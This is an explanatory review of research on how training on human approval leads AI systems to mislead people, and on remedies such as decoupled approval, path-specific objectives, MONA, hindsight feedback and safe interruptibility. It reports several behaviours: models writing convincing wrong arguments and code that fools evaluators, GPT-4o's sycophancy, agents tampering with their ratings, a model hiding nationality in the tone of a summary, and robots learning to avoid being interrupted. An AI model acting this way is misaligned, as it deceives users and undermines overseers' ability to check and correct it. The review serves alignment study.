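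Before training, the reading model often argued badly for a wrong answer, for instance by defending one choice and then concluding with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or selected was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people had to rely on a few tests of their own. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the untrained model's program failed the first one.

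Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, became less accurate, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people either. Models trained on actual correctness improved at the tasks and misled people much less when the models were wrong, which is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

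Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Detectors that catch deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

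The programming experiment has a weakness that the reading experiment lacks. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and it matched human judgments fairly well. But a reward that ignores difficult cases is bound to favour programs that fail them. Both experiments also used small models and tight time limits, and experts with more time might have found many more of the errors.

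### The update that users liked

A similar problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. According to OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawal, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

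OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

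Before the release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check on the training because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If a model has learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, this will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. Satisfaction also doesn't show that people are checking the answers. In the 2026 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted more faulty recommendations from the assistant that made them feel better understood.

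OpenAI's account is the strongest evidence that approval training can cause trouble outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no measure of how many people the update harmed. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases, and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings looked good.

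Suppose a coding agent can't find a file it needs, finishes the rest of the job, and doesn't mention the missing file in its report. If raters see only the report, training on their approval could reinforce the omission, as it did with the hidden installation errors. But an agent might also fail to mention the file because it lost track of it or thought it unimportant, so the omission alone wouldn't show that approval was the cause.

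Whatever the reason, an operator shouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary. If the surrounding software records every failed step in a log the agent can't edit, the operator can see that the file was missing even if the agent doesn't mention it.

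## How can an agent learn from people without a reason to manipulate them?

A log that the agent can't edit helps an operator notice an omission, but the agent still has a reason to leave things out if the operator's rating sets its score. The safety data and judge filters that Williams and colleagues tried had a similar weakness, because they removed some bad examples without removing the agent's reason to produce them. Other researchers have tried to redesign the objective or the training so that manipulating people no longer benefits the agent.

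The problem fits in a small causal diagram, in which each arrow means "affects":

action → operator's state → response → reward

An agent can raise its reward by changing the operator's state, which is what they believe, want and feel. For example, when a chatbot praises a user's plan to gamble, the user feels supported and gives a thumbs-up, which raises the chatbot's reward. An agent can also get the same reward honestly, through the results of its work.

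An agent has an influence incentive when its objective or training gives it a reason to change the operator's state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers an informal test. Suppose the agent could choose its effect on the operator separately from all its other effects. If that choice would affect its reward, the agent has the incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a corresponding rule for diagrams, in which the incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the action through the operator's state to the reward.

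Cutting any arrow in the chain removes the incentive to manipulate. But the agent also learns what the operator wants through some of these arrows, so each remedy has to cut or weaken an arrow without losing too much of that information.

| Remedy | Link it cuts or weakens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenceable learning | From the agent's actions to the objective it learns | Settles in advance which fact the agent has to discover |
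| Decoupled approval | From an action to its own rating | The operator rates a different action from the one the agent takes |
| Path-specific objectives | From the action to the operator's state, in the agent's calculations | Scores each action as if it had not changed the operator |
| Short-horizon optimisation | From later responses to the reward for this action | Counts only the rating for the current step |
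| Hindsight feedback | From the operator's expectations to the rating | The operator rates the agent after seeing the consequences |
| Safe interruptibility | From interruptions to what the agent learns | Keeps interruptions from lowering or raising the value of a plan |

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child choosing a career to show what can go wrong when an agent learns its objective while also trying to achieve it. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because being a doctor is harder. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so asks the mother.

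They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the expected outcome of what it learns. Let h be everything the agent sees and does, and let E(R | h) be the average of the reward functions it might hold afterwards. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × E(R | h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and after anything the agent has seen so far. The sum runs over every possible h. The warehouse robot's belief about the shelf had the same property, since its average estimate after listening for a "stop" was the 10% it started with.

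| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Is the process riggable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | No, but the choice of parent still matters when they disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Yes |

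An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every objective to get the answer that offers the most reward. If asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 whatever the career, the child would still ask her, because 9 is more than 1. Such an agent may also refuse to learn. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent two parents who would both say "doctor". The agent gave each career equal weight until it asked, so heading straight for the banker's money seemed to be worth about 5, and it never asked, although it could predict the answer.

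An unriggable learning process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

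The stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the objective depends only on facts the agent's actions can't change. The first row of the table meets this condition, because the parents' shared view is a fact and asking either one reveals it. An assistance game with a fixed θ also meets it. Designers can make other processes uninfluenceable by defining the objective counterfactually, for example as whatever the operator would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a letter, but a forgery contains no information about what the operator would have written.

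This solution requires designers to define a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, it will "almost certainly be riggable". This is an awkward limitation, since operators often discover what they forgot to specify only when they see the agent at work.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

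Decoupled approval keeps the operator's rating but separates it from the action that might have corrupted it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use these steps:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out the first and asks the operator about the second.
3. The operator rates the second action, taking its long-term effects into account.
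4. Training changes the probability of the second action according to that rating.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper with its ratings. Work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Work then scores 6 and tampering 5, so training favours work.

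The method assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. If tampering raised only its own rating, that rating would average 5 while the rating for work stayed at 1. Training would still favour work if the agent started out tampering less than 10% of the time, because the inflated rating would then average less than 1. Persuasion often raises ratings unevenly. If a chatbot convinces a user that gambling is harmless, the user will rate encouragement to gamble more highly, but not advice to save.

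Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
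| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came when the researchers switched to approval and stopped rewarding the agent for later steps, before they added decoupling. With a short horizon, the agent has no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling also removes its reason to push blocks that happen to be nearby.

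The approval signal came from a program that could already do the task, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. People may also find it harder to judge an action they never see, because they have to imagine what would have followed.

### Leaving the operator's state out of the score

Path-specific objectives let an agent's actions affect people but keep those effects from raising the agent's score. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, such as a user's political views. The agent then predicts how that part would develop under some default behaviour, and scores each possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

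In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1 and a short path is worth 10, but somebody is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the change even though it has no reason to cause it.

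The method is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty, such as when a designer would have to decide which political views a news app should encourage. It isn't needed to stop an agent from pushing people into rivers, because a designer could simply penalise that.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly, without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. The preferences still changed, however, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An agent with no incentive to change people can still do so as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects on the delicate part are unlikely to do harm, which is difficult to prove.

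The designer also needs to know how people would have changed without the agent's influence. Experiments alone can't measure this beyond a single step, so the designer has to rely on a model or a rough substitute, such as assuming that preferences don't change.

### One step at a time

Suppose a coding agent writes some tests and then a program, and earns points for writing correct tests and for passing them. Thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1 point for being correct. The program earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training adds these rewards together, so thorough tests are worth 1.6 and easy ones 2, and the agent learns to write easy tests.

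Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by training each step only on its own score:

- Ordinary training: reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …
- MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful a step will be later. It lets the agent learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. In the example, both kinds of test now score 1, so training no longer favours the easy ones.

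The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that is now several generations old. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and bad programs, and earned high scores. With MONA, it scored lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably if the teacher was Welsh, but if the teacher was English, it warned that little money was left over. With MONA training, the model did about as well as possible without using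 nationality.

The researchers' penalty for any mention of nationality did not cause the model to hide the information, although this looks like a model learning to evade its monitor. In one run they accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information.

MONA works only if the approval is a prediction of the outcome rather than a measurement of it. When the researchers instead based the approval on the result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hidden nationality came back.

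This restriction can stop an agent from taking good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a mistake, and an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering the person who is about to give a rating, so it probably would not have prevented much of the harm in the short conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated.

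### Ratings after the purchase

Flattery and false promises often work because people rate an answer before they find out what it leads to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. The customer rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

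The chatbot can still raise the customer's hopes, but its claims don't change the television's resolution in the simulation. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't skew the results in its own favour.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on simulated customers, then had 200 people each shop with one of them. They scored each person's true benefit as −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price.

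| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The study was simpler than real shopping because the chatbots' replies were scripted and each customer had one clear requirement. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more afterwards, so hindsight would not have exposed a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase, like the booking model that persuaded users to stay at home.

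Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight is the wrong approach for very capable agents. Judging an agent by outcomes gives it a reason to find multi-step plans that make outcomes look good. The loan experiment showed this when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues would rather use predictions and deal with one-step tricks in other ways.

The shopping experiment counted an outcome as good when customers got what they needed, while the data in the loan experiment rewarded a kind of discrimination that the designers didn't want. Hindsight feedback seems a good choice when the outcome is easy to check and hard for the agent to fake. When the agent can influence the check, a prediction made beforehand is safer, even if it is less accurate.

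### Why some learners avoid the stop button

An interruption can affect what an agent learns even if nobody intends it as a rating. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a corridor to a delivery worth 10, or a longer route to one worth 6. Its operator makes it turn back in the corridor half the time, and it then earns nothing.

In the corridor, turning back is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 10. A learning method called Sarsa values the corridor by what the robot does next, including when the operator overrides it. The average is 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route and avoid being interrupted. If interruptions usually led to a reward, such as a recharge, it could learn to seek them. Another method, Q-learning, values the corridor by the best action available there, so the corridor's value stays at 10 however often the operator steps in, as long as the robot sometimes gets through.

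In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong formally defined this property as safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under interruptions would eventually be the best one without them. Q-learning meets this definition if the agent explores enough. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa can easily be modified to meet it too.

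*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible unless modified. PPO, often used to train language models, is a policy gradient method. A developer who lets users stop a model during training should therefore check how the stopped attempts affect its score.

Safe interruptibility affects only what an agent learns from being stopped. It doesn't make the agent obey a stop order. It also discards any information the interruption gives about the objective, so the robot will keep using the corridor even if its operator had a good reason for turning it back.

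### People change anyway

The remedies so far mostly assume that the operator has settled preferences for the agent to learn or protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's preferences change with or without an agent. If Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger, the assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her later one.

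On one definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. For example, an app can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the app adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him raises the total from the third step onwards.

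A shorter horizon would prevent that plan, since the first step scores −100. But it could make other kinds of influence more attractive. For example, clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose judgement should count, and find a fault in each.

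| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | The same, and their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The agent holds them to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them to improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
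| The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they change | Often, doing nothing is the only policy left |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait, and an agent that can't plan |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the agent | Often, doing nothing is the only policy left |

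Path-specific objectives fall under the fourth standard, which ignores changes in preferences but can still lead an agent to cause them. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate a poet's life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

The examples are deliberately simple, and the agent in them knows exactly how each person would change. That strengthens the objection, because the conflict remains even when the agent has nothing left to learn. The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

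Carroll and colleagues offer two partial answers. The first is their own standard, the last in the table, which permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. In Bob's case it permits nothing, which they suggest may be a reason not to build such a system. The second is their observation that people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should take priority, so an agent might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

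The objection also matters less for some tasks than for others. A shopping chatbot that lies about a television's resolution fails the customer by almost any of the eight standards, and hindsight feedback can reduce such lies even if designers haven't settled which preferences should count. Therapy and education are harder because people use them in order to change. Designers have to decide which changes the agent may encourage, but they can at least let users see and revise that decision. For instance, when Alice sets her rule, her assistant could ask whether she wants it to refuse the order outright or to remind her and then place it.
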